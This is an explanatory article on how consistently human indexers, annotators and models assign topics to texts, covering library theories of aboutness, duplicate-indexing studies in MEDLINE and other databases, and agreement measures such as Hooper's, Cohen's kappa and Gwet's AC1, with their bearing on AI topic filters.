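# How consistently humans and models decide which topic a text belongs to

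## What it means for a text to belong to a topic

Topic assignment means deciding what a text is about and recording the decision as a category from an agreed set. Librarians have done it longest. They use the term "indexer" for a person or program that assigns subject terms to documents so that others can find them. Language researchers do much the same when they ask annotators to label texts and then use the labels to train or test a model. AI companies now also sort requests to their models by topic, and block or redirect some of them.

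Competent people often give the same text different topics. Karen Markey reviewed 57 studies of indexers in 1984 and found consistency between 4 and 84 per cent (reported in Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016, *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification*). Carelessness explains some of that spread, but some of it arises because deciding what topic a text belongs to is harder than it looks.

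### A page about captopril

Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, grew out of research on the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. In 1965 the pharmacologist Sérgio Ferreira described a mixture of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from the venom, and then took a freeze-dried sample to John Vane's laboratory in London. According to *Sérgio Ferreira and Bothrops jararaca at the Royal College of Surgeons, London* (Bakhle and Ferreira, 2023), the mixture blocked an enzyme in the lungs that produces angiotensin II, a substance that narrows blood vessels, and Ferreira and Vane persuaded the drug company Squibb to look for a synthetic compound that would do the same. Squibb's David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti worked with a venom peptide that lowered blood pressure but had to be injected, according to *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms* (Mathai, Nair and Alangode, 2026). They then designed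 a small molecule that binds the zinc atom at the enzyme's active site. US regulators approved it as captopril in 1981. The tablet contains no venom, because the chemists modelled the drug on the venom peptides rather than extracting it from them.

An indexer could reasonably file a one-page account of this story under pharmacology, toxicology or history of medicine. Pharmacology fits because the page explains how a compound acts on an enzyme and how chemists turned that action into a treatment. Toxicology, the study of poisons and their effects, fits because the discovery began with research into what a venom does to the circulation. History of medicine fits because the page gives a dated sequence of people, laboratories and decisions, as historians of medicine do. Bakhle and Ferreira's article is a memoir of a pharmacologist in the journal *Toxins*, so a librarian could argue for any of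 the three headings from its first page. Any colleague could show that astronomy would be the wrong choice, but nobody has an argument of that kind for preferring one of the three.

### Why the subject is not there to be read off

Librarians call a text's relation to its topic "aboutness". Robert Fairthorne introduced the word to their literature in 1969, according to *The Life and Times of Aboutness* (Rondeau, 2014). *‘Aboutness’ as a strategy for retrieval in the social sciences* (Swift, Winn and Bramer, 1978) still described the meaning of "about" as "far from clear", although the whole model of indexing depended on it. The international standard for indexing, ISO 5963, prescribes three steps: establish the subject of the document, pick out its main concepts, and express those concepts in the permitted terms. The first step is already difficult. Library manuals list places to look, such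 as the title and the table of contents, but give little guidance on how to determine the subject from them.

Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who had worked as a librarian at Berkeley, discussed that gap in his book *Two Kinds of Power* (1968). White, in *Patrick Wilson*, describes the four methods Wilson considered and what he found wrong with each.

An indexer might look for the author's purpose, but authors often have several purposes or misdescribe the one they have. The writer of the captopril page may have wanted both to explain a drug and to honour a friend. The indexer might instead ask what stands out from the background, but the answer depends on the reader. A snake specialist will remember the viper, and a cardiologist will remember the enzyme. Counting references seems more objective, but it can mistake a text's setting for its topic. Patrick Wilson's example was a history that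 constantly mentions Petrograd, where it is set, but is really about a succession of people and what they did. Counting can also miss the right term, because a text entirely about someone's political career need not contain the words "political career". The remaining method is to find the rule that holds the text together and explains why the author included some things and left others out. Authors seldom state such a rule, so the indexer has to supply it, and Wilson called the result "a piece of artistry on our part".

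Patrick Wilson concluded that the notion of a subject is indeterminate, because for some texts it can be impossible in principle to decide which of two equally precise descriptions gives the subject. He accepted that descriptions can be wrong, as Rondeau points out, and denied only that one of them must be uniquely right. He also granted that most filing schemes are too coarse for fine distinctions to matter much to a working cataloguer. White thinks the argument applies best to books in libraries and that indexing journal articles, in medicine for example, is probably more predictable.

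W. J. Hutchins, drawing on linguistics, gave a different reason in two papers of 1977 and 1978. An author takes some knowledge for granted and adds something new, and readers come for what is new to them. An indexer cannot know what each reader already knows, and so has to work from the document's place in the state of knowledge as a whole. Hutchins therefore advised indexers to describe what the author presupposes and leave the new part to abstracts. Under this rule, two pages on captopril could report identical facts and still be indexed under different topics, because an author writing for doctors will presuppose high blood pressure and its treatment, while one writing for venom researchers will presuppose the viper. Beghtol's *Bibliographic Classification Theory and Text Linguistics* quotes Hutchins's warning that "we should never talk of *the* subject of a document".

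Beghtol held that a text has a fairly permanent aboutness and that what varies is its meaning, by which she meant the use a particular reader makes of it. She conceded that this distinction was unproven, and one case she describes fits it poorly. The Classification Research Group, whose members specialised in designing library classifications, wanted to test whether they could classify documents consistently, but they could not agree on what the documents were about. The chairman eventually decided the subjects himself, and the members then agreed on the best classes. A 1988 study by Hovi, which Rondeau summarises, found nearly the opposite. Its classifiers were almost unanimous about the main subjects of books but picked out different important concepts depending on the classification system they were using. These two reports suggest that disagreement can arise either when people identify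 a subject or when they translate it into a scheme, but they are too few to establish how often subjects are indeterminate.

Hjørland, in *Subject (of documents)*, raises a more practical objection to Patrick Wilson's position, which he finds unnecessarily agnostic. For Hjørland, a subject label exists to bring documents to people who could use them, and should be judged by whether it draws a distinction those people need. His example is "Studies in Crop Variation", a 1921 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher. An agricultural index should file it under crops, but its lasting importance lies in experimental design and sampling, which the title does not mention. Hjørland's view makes the puzzle less troubling, but has the drawback that two libraries can disagree about the same book without either being mistaken. A feminist library that buys a book on Napoleon presumably does so for its information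 about women of the period, and should label it accordingly, while a general historical library may not.

### How many topics a text may have

Some disagreements arise only because the scheme is single-label, meaning that each text gets exactly one category. A multi-label scheme allows several. Golub and colleagues note that indexers typically give a document between 3 and 20 terms so that people can find it in many ways, whereas classification into one class mainly serves to group similar documents for browsing. A single-label scheme requires choosing one of the three headings for the captopril page, but a multi-label scheme allows all three, which removes the disagreement.

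Indexers can still disagree over how many of a text's subjects to record. Librarians call this number exhaustivity, and higher exhaustivity means a lower threshold of importance for including a subject. The Library of Congress tells its cataloguers to assign headings only for topics that make up at least 20 per cent of a work. If two sentences of the captopril page deal with how the lungs process peptides, a high-exhaustivity index should include lung physiology, but the Library of Congress rule would exclude it. Because the same label is correct under one policy and wrong under another, comparing two indexers means little unless both followed the same policy. They also need to label at the same level of detail, or specificity, such as "drugs", "blood-pressure drugs" or "captopril".

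Most large collections also restrict indexers to a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of permitted subject terms. The best known in medicine is Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the US National Library of Medicine created in 1954. An article that uses only the phrase "heart attacks" gets the MeSH term *Myocardial Infarction*, so a search for that term finds it along with articles that use the technical name. The list removes disagreement about wording, but the indexer must still judge whether the article is about heart attacks.

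### Four things a label may record

A topic label may record that a text contains a certain word, that it discusses a certain subject, why someone wrote or requested it, or what harm could result from it. People who use the same label to record different things will disagree even if none of them makes a mistake.

A text can use a word without being about the thing it names, and some records in PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's search service, have been filed under the wrong topic for this reason. Since April 2022, programs have assigned the MeSH subject terms for all the journals in PubMed's MEDLINE collection. In *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, the librarian Paije Wilson (2025) examined all 1,705 records that such programs had filed under *Malus*, the genus of apple trees, without human review. Of these, 135 (7.9 per cent) had nothing to do with apples. In 80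 of the 135, the word came from a metaphor, simile or idiom, such as "bad apples" or "apple of one's eye". Another 50 contained a name, most often that of the company Apple, and one mentioned Isaac Newton in passing. The older programs relied mostly on how often and where keywords appeared in the title and abstract, and on the terms assigned to similar records. This method is close to the reference-counting that Patrick Wilson rejected in 1968.

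A machine-learning program replaced the older programs in 2024, and all 82 of its records in the sample were correct. Paije Wilson rightly wants a larger sample. Still, about 5 per cent of the records for articles from 2022 to 2024 were wrong, and at that rate 82 records would contain about four mistakes. If the newer records were otherwise similar, the chance of finding no mistakes would be less than 2 per cent. The confusion of word and subject therefore seems to be a fault of the older programs more than of automatic indexing in general.

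The opposite error is to miss a subject that a text is about. Albrechtsen (1993), in *Subject analysis*, describes an experiment with the online manual of the UNIX operating system. The UNIX tool COMM compares two text files, but the word "compare" and its synonyms appear nowhere in the documentation. Software engineers saw the subject at once, but an index built from the words alone would have missed it. Both errors occur in the PubMed record for "Tackling Metastasis", an editorial in *Nature Cancer*. In May 2025 the record carried the terms *Football* and *Athletic Performance* and none for cancer.

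A text's purpose is harder to tell from its words than its subject is. Patrick Wilson imagined two catalogues with identical headings. In one, the cataloguer files each text under the closest description of its subject, and in the other, under whatever the text would most help someone to study. A book on chimpanzees goes under chimpanzees in the first catalogue and might go under concept formation in children in the second. In practice, cataloguers mix the two rules without saying so. White found guides to conducting surveys, collections of reusable questionnaires, and reports of survey results under the Library of Congress heading "Social Surveys", though only the guides are about surveys. Patrick Wilson doubted that anyone could file by use on a large scale, because people are bad at guessing what future readers will need. When the text is a request to an AI model, the purpose that matters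 is the asker's, which the text may not reveal, since a nursing student and a poisoner can type the same question about venom.

How harmful a text is depends on what it would enable someone to do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril to illustrate the difficulty. To develop the medicine, scientists isolated components of venom that make human blood pressure crash. Research like this is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A page written to inform readers about how the drug was made might mention venom but give a poisoner almost no help. A request for laboratory instructions to isolate the toxic fraction could fall under the same subject heading and carry a much greater risk.

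### When a topic decides whether a model answers

In a library, a doubtful topic label makes someone search longer. AI companies also use such labels to block or reroute requests, with systems called topic filters. Anthropic runs one for biology on its Claude Fable 5 model. Small classifiers check for restricted content, and when one detects it, a less capable model takes over the request.

A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. It can judge text inside a filter or label it for other uses, such as testing another model. It only labels the text, so someone still has to decide what should happen to it.

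That decision depends on the refusal policy, the rules for which requests a model should decline, answer or answer in part. Two companies can agree that a question is about snake venom but have different policies on answering it.

A filter usually makes a single-label choice, in or out, using a category definition, the written rule for what belongs to the topic. Suppose the restricted topic is toxicology. The filter should block the captopril page if the definition covers any discussion of how venom affects the body, but not if it covers only instructions for obtaining or using a toxin.

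## How agreement is measured, and why the measures differ

Librarians and language researchers compare topic decisions in different ways. A librarian usually has two lists of subject terms for the same document and counts how many terms the lists share. A language researcher usually has a yes-or-no label on each of many texts, counts how often two annotators gave the same label, and then subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Each group uses several formulas that can give very different results for the same data.

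### Comparing two lists of terms

Inter-indexer consistency is the degree to which two indexers give the same document the same terms. Most studies measure it with a formula that Hooper proposed in 1965, according to Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*. It divides the shared terms by all the distinct terms the two indexers used. If one indexer used *a* terms, the other used *b*, and *c* terms appear on both lists, then

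H = c / (a + b − c)

Rolling proposed another formula in 1981, which divides twice the number of shared terms by the sum of both lists:

R = 2c / (a + b)

Suppose one indexer gives an article 8 terms, another gives it 10, and 6 of the terms match. Between them they have used 12 distinct terms, so Hooper's measure is 6/12, or 50 per cent. Rolling's is 12/18, or 67 per cent. Anyone can convert one result into the other:

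R = 2H / (1 + H)

Rolling's figure is higher than Hooper's unless the lists match completely or not at all. The gap is largest, at 17 points, when Hooper's figure is about 41 per cent. Two studies can therefore seem to disagree only because they used different formulas. *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO* (Leininger, 2000) applied both to the same records and got averages ten points apart. Statisticians know Hooper's formula as the Jaccard measure and Rolling's as the Dice coefficient, although *Exploring Inter Tagger Consistency Measures* (Kipp, 2009) uses the name Jaccard for both.

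Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, also describes an asymmetric method, which compares the shared terms with each list separately. In the example above, the 6 shared terms make up 75 per cent of the shorter list and 60 per cent of the longer one. If a researcher treats the longer list as correct, 75 per cent is the shorter list's precision (the share of its terms that are right) and 60 per cent is its recall (the share of the right terms that it contains). Rolling's figure is the harmonic mean of the two, which machine-learning researchers call the F1 score. The same formulas therefore work when a program replaces one indexer. Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, used Hooper's measure to compare the US National Library of Medicine's indexing program with its human indexers.

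Indexers can see the same subject in a text and still have a low agreement figure. In one of Iivonen's examples, an indexer gave a Finnish book about labour disputes at a paper mill five terms, and another gave it three of the same five. Hooper's formula gives 60 per cent, although the two differed only in exhaustivity. A further indexer used a near-synonym for "labour disputes" and shared no term with anyone. Researchers usually measure a group's agreement by averaging Hooper's figure over all its pairs. Adding this indexer to a group of three cut the average from 31 to 16 per cent.

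Some researchers give partial credit for near matches. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva counted "biomedical journals" and "scientific journals" as half a match. In their example, one list has three terms and the other has four, with one full match and one half match. Hooper's formula gives 27 per cent agreement with the half match and 17 per cent without it.

Neither formula corrects for chance agreement, and with a large vocabulary no correction is needed. MeSH had 27,455 main terms in 2015, so two indexers who each picked ten at random would share a term on about one article in 275. Chance agreement matters much more when the only possible answers are yes and no.

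### Allowing for luck in yes-or-no labels

Raw agreement, P, is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. Two annotators who label by tossing coins will agree on half the texts. If they label at random but each says yes 90 per cent of the time, they will agree on 82 per cent (Vach and Gerke, 2023, *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*). Researchers have proposed several corrections for chance agreement, based on different assumptions about how it arises.

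The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the most widely used one, Cohen's kappa, in 1960:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts that each annotator places in the topic. E is the agreement expected if both annotators labeled texts at random, independently of each other, while keeping those shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. With more than two categories, E is the product of the two annotators' shares for each category, summed over all categories.

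Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D / X

X = 2yn / (t(t − 1))

D is the share of texts on which the annotators differ. To find X, the researcher pools the labels from both annotators, giving *t* labels, of which *y* are yes and *n* are no. X is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool will differ. Pooling the labels treats the annotators as sharing one underlying rate of saying yes. If one says yes far more often than the other, the gap lowers alpha, whereas kappa is calculated using each annotator's own rate. Alpha can also be used when there are more than two annotators or when some of them skipped texts.

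The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a third correction, AC1, in the early 2000s:

AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G)

G = 2p(1 − p)

In this formula, p is the average of p₁ and p₂. Gwet assumes that annotators are certain about most texts and toss a fair coin for the rest. When at least one of them tosses a coin, they agree half the time, so the agreement due to luck is half the share of such texts. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when annotators place half the texts in the topic and falls towards 0 when they place almost none or almost all of them there. G is half this estimate. For K categories, G is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by K − 1, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out.

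### A worked case: a rare topic

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 texts for a filter on toxicology. Each flags 20 texts as belonging to the topic, and 12 of these are the same. Each therefore flags 8 texts that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 972.

They agree on 984 of the 1,000 texts, so raw agreement is 98.4 per cent. Both flagged 12 of the 28 texts that at least one of them flagged, so Hooper's measure is 43 per cent. For kappa, E is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0232/0.0392, or about 0.59. For AC1, G is 0.0392, so AC1 is 0.9448/0.9608, or about 0.98. The table compares this case with two others, also with 1,000 texts.

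| Measure | 20 flagged each, 12 shared | 20 flagged each, none shared | 500 flagged each, 300 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.4% | 96.0% | 60.0% |
| Hooper | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| Rolling | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The spread in the first column comes from the 972 texts that nobody flagged. Raw agreement counts each of them as a success, however obvious it was, while Hooper's measure excludes them. Adding 9,000 texts about football, which neither annotator would flag, would raise raw agreement to 99.84 per cent and AC1 to 0.998, but Hooper's figure would stay at 43 per cent and kappa would rise only to 0.60. When both annotators flag the same share p of the texts, kappa equals (R − p)/(1 − p), where R is Rolling's measure, so it gets closer to R as the topic becomes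 rarer.

In the second column, the annotators never agree that a text belongs to the topic, yet raw agreement is still 96 per cent and AC1 is still 0.96. The third column shows a weakness of Hooper's measure. It is again 43 per cent, but random labelling would already produce 33 per cent when each annotator flags half the texts. Kappa is only 0.20 because these two annotators agree little more than they would by chance.

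Someone designing a filter usually wants to know how often a second competent person would confirm a flag. In the first column, that happens for 12 of 20 flags, or 60 per cent, which is Rolling's figure. Hooper's 43 per cent is the share of flagged texts that both annotators flagged. Raw agreement is useful for estimating the number of disagreements, since at 98.4 per cent two people would still differ on 16,000 of every million requests. AC1 is of little use here because it is high whether the annotators share 12 flags or none. None of these figures gives the share of a filter's alarms that are false.

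All the useful figures in this case also rest on only 28 texts, so Hooper's 43 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Kappa is just as unstable. Boguslav and Cohen warn in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* that kappa becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in chance agreement once chance agreement exceeds about 0.5, and here it is 0.96. If the annotators had shared 10 flags instead of 12, raw agreement would have been less than half a percentage point lower, but kappa would have dropped from 0.59 to 0.49.

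Researchers can get more texts on a rare topic by deliberately collecting likely examples, but this changes kappa too. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe. A quarter were a random sample, which resembles ordinary traffic. Half were posts that Bluesky had already moderated or close matches to them, and the rest came from verified organisations. The reported kappa of 0.813 is consistent with pooling all 4,000 posts, of which about 30 per cent were unsafe. Among the 1,000 random posts, only 27 were unsafe in the final labels and the two annotators had at first disagreed on 31, so kappa for these posts was at most about 0.62.

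Majumdar and colleagues used AC1 to measure agreement between models. For two of the models, it was 0.78 on the already moderated posts and higher on the other groups. The random posts are nearly all safe, so a high AC1 on that group is weak evidence that the models flag the same unsafe posts.

### The kappa paradox

Kappa's critics object to the same behaviour that makes it informative about rare topics. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) reviews two paradoxes that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. In the better known one, often called the kappa paradox, annotators can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 texts. Kappa is 0.80 if each flags 50 texts, but only 0.44 if each flags 10.

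The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when annotators flag different numbers of texts. If two people each flag 70 of 100 texts and make the same decision on 60 of the 100, kappa is 0.05. If one flags 70 and the other flags only 30 of those 70, they also make the same decision on 60, but kappa is 0.31.

Vach and Gerke think critics have exaggerated these problems, and their argument is convincing for the first paradox. If two annotators each say yes to 90 per cent of texts, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent, so the lowest possible raw agreement is 80 per cent. At that level, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. A measure that ignored how common the topic is would give this pair the same score as a pair that agreed on 80 per cent of a balanced set.

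The second paradox is harder to dismiss, though kappa does reflect something real. In the example, the stricter annotator chose only texts that the other also chose, so the two may rank the texts alike and differ only in their cutoffs. That difference matters a great deal for a filter, and kappa alone does not reveal it.

Several statisticians have proposed replacements or additions. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for yes and for no. In the toxicology example, this gives 60 per cent, which is Rolling's measure again, and 99.2 per cent. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested an adjusted kappa, 2P − 1, alongside two indexes that show how rare the category is and how far the annotators' rates differ. The adjusted kappa only rescales raw agreement, so it is 0.97 in the same example. Bangdiwala's B-statistic is a fraction. Its numerator is the square of the number of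 texts both annotators flagged plus the square of the number neither flagged. Its denominator is the product of the two annotators' totals of flagged texts plus the product of their totals of unflagged texts. For the toxicology example, this gives (12² + 972²) / (20 × 20 + 980 × 980), or 0.98.

Shankar and Bangdiwala tested several of these measures on invented tables and recommended Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when most cases fall into one category. In one of their tables, the raters agree on some cases in one category but never on a case in the other. Kappa is negative, while B and AC1 are very close to raw agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala count this in favour of B and AC1, but if the category without agreement were a filter's restricted topic, the designer would need to know that the raters had never agreed on a text belonging to it.

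AC1 has another problem with rare topics. In the toxicology example, Gwet's estimate implies that at least one annotator guessed, with even odds, on about 78 of the 1,000 texts. One of the two must then have guessed on at least 39 texts and flagged about 20 of them by chance, which accounts for every flag that annotator made. AC1 is still 0.98. Vach and Gerke trace the problem to the formula for G, which is also the probability that two random annotators with the same rate will disagree. They find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement.

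*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that experts still disagree about which measures are legitimate, though almost all consider raw agreement the most flawed. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) attributes some of kappa's popularity to statistical software that lacked the alternatives. For a yes-or-no topic, a researcher can avoid most of the argument by publishing four counts: the texts flagged by both annotators, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Readers can calculate any of the measures from these counts.

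### Turning numbers into words

Many papers translate their kappa into a verbal grade, usually with the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below 0 are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted the records of patients in Winnipeg and New Orleans into four grades, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same grade for 43 per cent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 per cent of the New Orleans patients. The counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, which are both "fair" on the scale, although the neurologists disagreed on more than half the patients in each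 city. The scale also doesn't account for how serious a disagreement is. A level of agreement that is tolerable in a survey of where a disease occurs could be unacceptable in deciding whom to treat.

The Landis and Koch scale is even less meaningful when applied to measures other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, used the scale to grade AC1 in a study of 67 psychiatric patients, and many later papers have followed it. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa, often by a wide margin. The toxicology annotators' agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1 on the same labels.

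### Agreeing with oneself, and being right

All these formulas also work for one person labelling the same texts twice. In *A study of indexer consistency*, Hurwitz (1969) had an indexer re-index book chapters after four to six months and compared the two sets of terms. Iivonen reports that indexers agree with their own earlier work clearly more than they agree with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from stable differences in judgment, since random slips would lower both figures. If an annotator often contradicts their own earlier labels, a colleague's disagreement with them is harder to interpret.

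Labels can be bad even when agreement of either kind is high. Iivonen imagines two people who behave very consistently. They go ice fishing on the same lake, ignore the same warnings, set out from the same bay and both fall through the ice. A program that follows a fixed rule will give the same text the same label every time, even if the rule files articles about "bad apples" under apple trees.

Measuring correctness requires a reference label, which researchers treat as correct when they score an annotator or a model. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that statisticians often call agreement with such a standard "validity" and agreement between annotators "reliability". The same formula can measure both, so a reported kappa of 0.59 is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared. Reference labels also usually come from people. For the Bluesky posts, a third annotator settled,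 or adjudicated, most of the disagreements between the first two.

If the category definition gives one right answer for every text, each disagreement means at least one annotator made a mistake. The toxicology annotators differed on 16 texts, so they made at least 16 mistakes between them. Their agreement on other texts does not limit how many more they made, because they could have mislabeled the same text, such as by both flagging a page on captopril under a definition that covers only instructions for obtaining or using a toxin. If the definition doesn't settle how to label a text, they can disagree about it without either having made a mistake.

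## How far human indexers and annotators agree

Databases sometimes index the same article twice by accident. These duplicates provide some of the best evidence on human agreement, because neither indexer knew that anyone would compare their work. In many experiments the indexers did know, which may have changed how they worked. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva report that agreement in both kinds of study since the 1960s ranged from roughly 10 to 60 per cent. Most researchers used Hooper's measure, and so do the percentages of agreement below, unless the text names another.

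### Articles indexed twice

In *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, Funk and Reid (1983) found 760 articles from 42 journal issues that had been indexed twice in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database. Agreement was 74.7 per cent for check tags (the required labels for things like species, sex and age group), 56.6 per cent for place names, and 48.2 per cent for the other main headings, which describe what an article is about. If one indexer gave an article a particular main heading, the other did too a little under two-thirds of the time.

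Indexers probably agree more on check tags because they all answer the same short list of questions. An indexer has to record whether the subjects were men or women, and whether they were people or mice, without judging whether these facts are important enough to include. For main headings, the indexer chooses from thousands and also decides how many to assign.

Earlier studies of medical indexing, which Mork and colleagues collected, gave similar results. Lancaster found 46.1 per cent agreement on 16 articles in 1968, and Leonard found 48.2 per cent on 100 articles in 1975. Both counted check tags together with main headings. Counted the same way, Funk and Reid's figure was 55.4 per cent. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) states that there are no known published agreement figures for the library's indexers. This overlooks Funk and Reid's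 study but suggests that nobody has repeated it recently.

Agreement was similar in psychology. Leininger compared 60 records that the PsycINFO database had processed twice between 1996 and 1998, and found 49.0 per cent agreement overall and 66.2 per cent on check tags. Agreement on the codes PsycINFO uses to sort articles into subject classes was 44.2 per cent by Hooper's measure and 45.0 per cent by Rolling's. The two measures give almost the same result when most records have a single code, since a single code either matches or doesn't.

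Average consistency can also be near 50 per cent when few individual documents have a figure close to that. Sievert and Andrews (1991), in *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, studied a database that allowed only one main heading and one or two subheadings per document, from a very small vocabulary. The indexing matched completely almost half the time and not at all almost half the time, giving an average of about 48 per cent.

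Agreement was much lower in LILACS, a health database to which almost 600 libraries in Latin America and the Caribbean contribute. Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues, in *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, found 97 documents with two records each. Average agreement was 31.6 per cent, and for half the documents it was 23 per cent or less. Even these figures are inflated, because the researchers found the duplicates by searching for the term "Mexico", which nearly every pair of records therefore shared.

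The LILACS study also shows that measured agreement can depend heavily on how empty lists are counted. Indexers could add secondary terms to narrow a main term or to record things such as age group, but for 43 of the 97 documents neither indexer added any. Average agreement on secondary terms is 49.6 per cent if an empty pair counts as perfect agreement, but 9.5 per cent if empty pairs are left out.

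### Two institutions with the same vocabulary

A shared vocabulary does little to make separate institutions choose the same index terms. In 1986 the US National Agricultural Library and Britain's Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux both indexed from the same thesaurus of 48,000 terms. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing Consistency*, compared the terms they gave to 236 articles from two journals. Agreement was 24 per cent for an agronomy journal and 45 per cent for an animal nutrition journal by Rolling's measure, or about 14 and 29 per cent by Hooper's.

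Many of the mismatches were between near-equivalents. One institution used "planting date" where the other used "sowing date", and "crop density" where the other used "plant density". Some terms differed in specificity. The British indexers gave one article the term "rumen gases", while the Americans listed the three gases instead. House rules also contributed to the mismatches. The American library required scientific names for crops before harvest and common names afterwards, contrary to the thesaurus's instructions.

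National libraries also index the same books differently. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (Tonta, 1991) compared the subject headings the two libraries had given to 82 books on library science from 1987. Both had used the Library of Congress's list of headings, and agreement averaged 16 per cent for exact matches and 36 per cent for partial ones.

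| Study | Documents | Terms compared | Agreement (Hooper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funk and Reid, MEDLINE | 760 | Check tags | 74.7% |
| Funk and Reid, MEDLINE | 760 | Main headings | 48.2% |
| Leininger, PsycINFO | 60 | All terms | 49.0% |
| Moreno Fernández and colleagues, LILACS | 97 | All terms | 31.6% |
| Reich and Biever, animal nutrition | 51 | All terms | about 29% |
| Tonta, two national libraries | 82 | Full headings | 16% |
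| Reich and Biever, agronomy | 185 | All terms | about 14% |

### Three libraries and 465,187 books

In the largest comparison, *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) matched the catalogues of Columbia, Harvard and Princeton and found 465,187 works to which all three libraries had assigned Library of Congress headings. The libraries shared a concept for 93.3 per cent of the works but had identical sets of headings for only 39.4 per cent.

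Many of these headings have a root followed by subdivisions, as in "Sociology--Research", where the root is "Sociology". Tang counts two headings as the same concept if they have the same root. Suppose the three libraries catalogue a book on how chemists developed captopril. The first assigns "Captopril--History", the second assigns that heading and "Venom--Therapeutic use", and the third assigns only "Captopril". All three lists contain the root "Captopril", so the book counts towards the 93.3 per cent. No two lists are the same, so it does not count towards the 39.4 per cent.

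The two headline figures therefore differ in two ways. One ignores subdivisions and the other does not, and one requires a single shared heading while the other requires a complete match. Tang's results make it possible to separate these effects:

| Agreement among the three libraries | Full headings | Roots only |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets identical | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| At least one heading in all three sets | 80.7% | 93.3% |
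| No heading shared by any two libraries | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Ignoring subdivisions raises agreement by 10 to 13 points. Asking for one shared heading instead of identical sets raises it by more than 40.

The table gives only limited support for Tang's conclusion that most disagreement is about granularity rather than topic. The libraries' sets of full headings differed for 60.6 per cent of the works, and dropping the subdivisions made the sets identical for only about one in six of these. For the rest, at least one library used a root that another did not. Some of those extra roots may be broader or narrower names for the same subject, which comparing roots would not reveal. Still, it seems most likely that cataloguers usually agree on one main subject but often disagree about which others to record. Of all the pairings of a book with a heading, 35.6 per cent appeared in only one of the three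 catalogues.

Comparing roots can also overstate agreement. "China--History" and "China--Foreign relations" have the same root, so two libraries that chose them would count as agreeing, although a historian might look under one heading and a diplomat under the other. Tang also gives a median overlap of 0.86 for roots, using Hooper's measure extended to three lists. The median is this high because just under half the works had identical roots and so scored 1, which puts the median work among the best of the rest.

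*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), which describes library tasks for testing models, calls Tang's comparison the strongest published statement of how far cataloguers disagree. The comparison's main weakness is that libraries copy records from one another. Three different cataloguing agencies produced the records for only 67,624 of the works, about 15 per cent. For the rest, two identical sets of headings may be the work of one cataloguer. Tang reports that agreement is only four or five points lower among the 67,624 and concludes that copying does not explain the result. For this check, Tang gives 76.9 per cent against 81.4 per cent for sharing at least one concept, but the second figure should be 93.3 per cent if it refers to the whole collection. The effect of copying is therefore uncertain. Tonta's 16 per cent is a further reason to suspect that fully independent cataloguers would produce identical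 sets less than 39.4 per cent of the time, though that study covered one subject and one year.

Tang also tested how well each library reproduced the headings on which the other two agreed. On average, a library matched 86.9 per cent of them exactly and 93.0 per cent by root. These figures are high partly because they exclude headings that only one of the other two libraries used, which are the most open to dispute.

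### What raises and lowers agreement

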